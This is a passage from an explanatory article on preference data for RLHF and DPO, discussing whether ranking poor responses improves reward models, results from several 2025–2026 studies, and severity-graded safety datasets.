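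| Responses used to improve the rubric | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Accuracy on strong pairs can be below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors. Replacing a good pair with a great one improved accuracy on strong pairs, slightly reduced it on weak ones, and raised the win rate, as the theory predicts. The last row, which adds diversity, fits the theory less well. It has the highest win rate, but accuracy fell slightly on strong pairs and rose on weak ones. Both accuracy changes are within sampling error for 1,000 prompts, so the table supports the theory without ruling out some benefit from accuracy on weak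 pairs.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by studying training step by step. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its score is above the current average. If two bad responses both score below average, swapping their order usually has little effect. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, but the researchers also built accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. These usually predicted a chatbot's performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak.

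They also found that some errors in the reward can speed up training. If the chatbot often writes D and rarely writes B, an accurate reward for D can keep training stuck on D for a long time. Scoring D as low as the bad responses would move the chatbot towards B sooner. A reward that recognises only the best choice could then train the chatbot faster than one that reflects the full ranking.

All these arguments assume that the reward model gives bad responses low scores. Gui and colleagues show that if its errors are largest for poor responses, a few of those responses can get very high scores by luck, and best-of-N then selects them. In one simulation, this made selection worse than picking at random. The problem was rare with real reward models, where the quality of the selected responses fell at large N only in some coding tests. Training only on best choices could make such errors more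 likely, because those choices give little information about poor responses.

### Whether the chosen or the rejected response matters more

With DPO, researchers can improve one response in each training pair and keep the other fixed. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one kind of pair at a time. The table shows the results for 41,633 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The last column averages the length-corrected AlpacaEval score with scores on four tests of knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics and instruction following.

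| Training pairs | AlpacaEval | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen response matters most. Raising its quality from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while lowering the rejected response's quality from high to worst added only 2.9. In another experiment, they kept the chosen responses the same and used worse rejected ones to widen the quality gap. This added at most 1.4 points.

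Their theory explains why. DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. A response that people almost never choose becomes unlikely anyway, so it makes little difference which bad responses appear on the rejected side. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) also reports diminishing returns, with no extra benefit from using responses more than two standard deviations from the average score. The training method in *HPS* (2025) is based on a similar judgement and gives most weight to the rejected responses that are hardest to tell from the best.

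The advantage of the chosen side is smaller across all five tests, at 4.4 points against 2.3. The last row of the table is also good evidence for ranking poor options, because training only on the order of the two worst responses produced more than half of the gain from best-over-worst pairs. But this result depended on the data. With 4,603 prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2, low-over-worst pairs left the five-test average one point below the starting model's.

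*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* instead finds little benefit from improving the chosen response once it is as good as what the model in training can produce. The results may differ partly because of the tests used, since AlpacaEval accounts for much of the effect that Pan and colleagues found. Both studies find that lowering the quality of the rejected response adds little once it is clearly worse than the chosen one. A developer who already has good responses can therefore skip most of the ranking among the worse ones without losing much average quality.

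### When no good response is available

The sampling example changes if the chatbot never writes B or D for some prompt, because A and C are then the top two options. If the reward model ranks C above A, the user gets C, the advice to lie, unless all 16 samples are A, so drawing more samples makes C more likely.

The lower order can also matter when good responses are common, if one bad response is much worse than another. With four samples, swapping A and C loses more value than swapping B and D once the gap in value between A and C is about eight times the gap between B and D. With 16 samples, the gap between A and C must be about 64,000 times as large as the gap between B and D. A developer who draws many samples can therefore worry less about the lower order, except for extreme harms or prompts where good responses are rare.

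Annotators who choose the same best response may still disagree about which response is most harmful. Suppose an office worker asks a chatbot how to stop a colleague from taking credit for their work. One response suggests talking to the manager, another suggests forging an email as evidence, and a third suggests secretly reading the colleague's private messages. Two annotators, Priya and Tom, both choose the first. Priya thinks forgery is the worst option because it could get someone fired for something they didn't do. Tom thinks reading the messages is worst because it invades the colleague's privacy.

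Priya and Tom's best choices are identical, as they were in Norton and Sutton, but their full rankings differ. The difference could matter later if a parent asks the chatbot how to find out whether a teenager is using drugs. If the chatbot writes only two responses, one recommending tricking the teenager into a confession and the other searching their phone, Priya's ranking favours the search and Tom's favours the trick. A reward model trained on their best choices has no basis for scoring either response higher. The full rankings would at least show the developer that there is a disagreement to settle.

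This inference can fail too, because Priya may judge a parent differently from a colleague. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises a related concern about T-REX and D-REX, which learn a reward once and keep it fixed while the robot explores situations that no demonstration covered. Ranking bad options gives the reward model more evidence about what to avoid, but developers still need new judgements when a system behaves in new ways.

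### Datasets that grade harmful responses

Several safety datasets record which of two responses is less harmful. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) describes one of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 83,400 response pairs with safety labels and separate preferences for harmlessness and helpfulness. The dataset can therefore rank two unsafe responses by harm. But the researchers trained their model only on pairs they considered safe, so their results don't show what training on rankings of unsafe responses would add.

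AI judges can also rank bad answers. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) instructs an AI judge to pick the less harmful of two answers, even if both may be harmful. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) collects nine responses to each of 53,101 questions about images and scores them all for harmlessness and helpfulness. However, its dataset provides only one preference pair per question, which leaves out most of the order among the worse responses.

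In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI graded unsafe responses as negligible, low, moderate or high in harm, based on how bad the worst outcome could be and how likely it was. It compared models trained mainly to decide whether to refuse with models trained to keep their responses safe. Unsafe responses from the second group were usually less severe. On malicious requests, a smaller share of that group's failures were high in harm and a larger share were low. This shows that training can change how badly a model fails as well as how often, but OpenAI compared training methods, not answer formats.

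None of these projects compares training on severity rankings with training on best choices, so the safety benefit of the extra ranks is still unknown. Researchers could test it by showing annotators one safe response and three harmful ones, then training one model on the best choices and another on the full rankings. They should use prompts for which the starting model rarely writes a safe response, and grade the severity of each failure. If 2% of each model's responses are unsafe, and the share of those that are severe falls from 40% to 20%, the fall would equal two standard errors with about 2,000 responses from each model. Researchers could easily miss that change if they measured only an ordinary win rate, because it would affect fewer than one response in 200.
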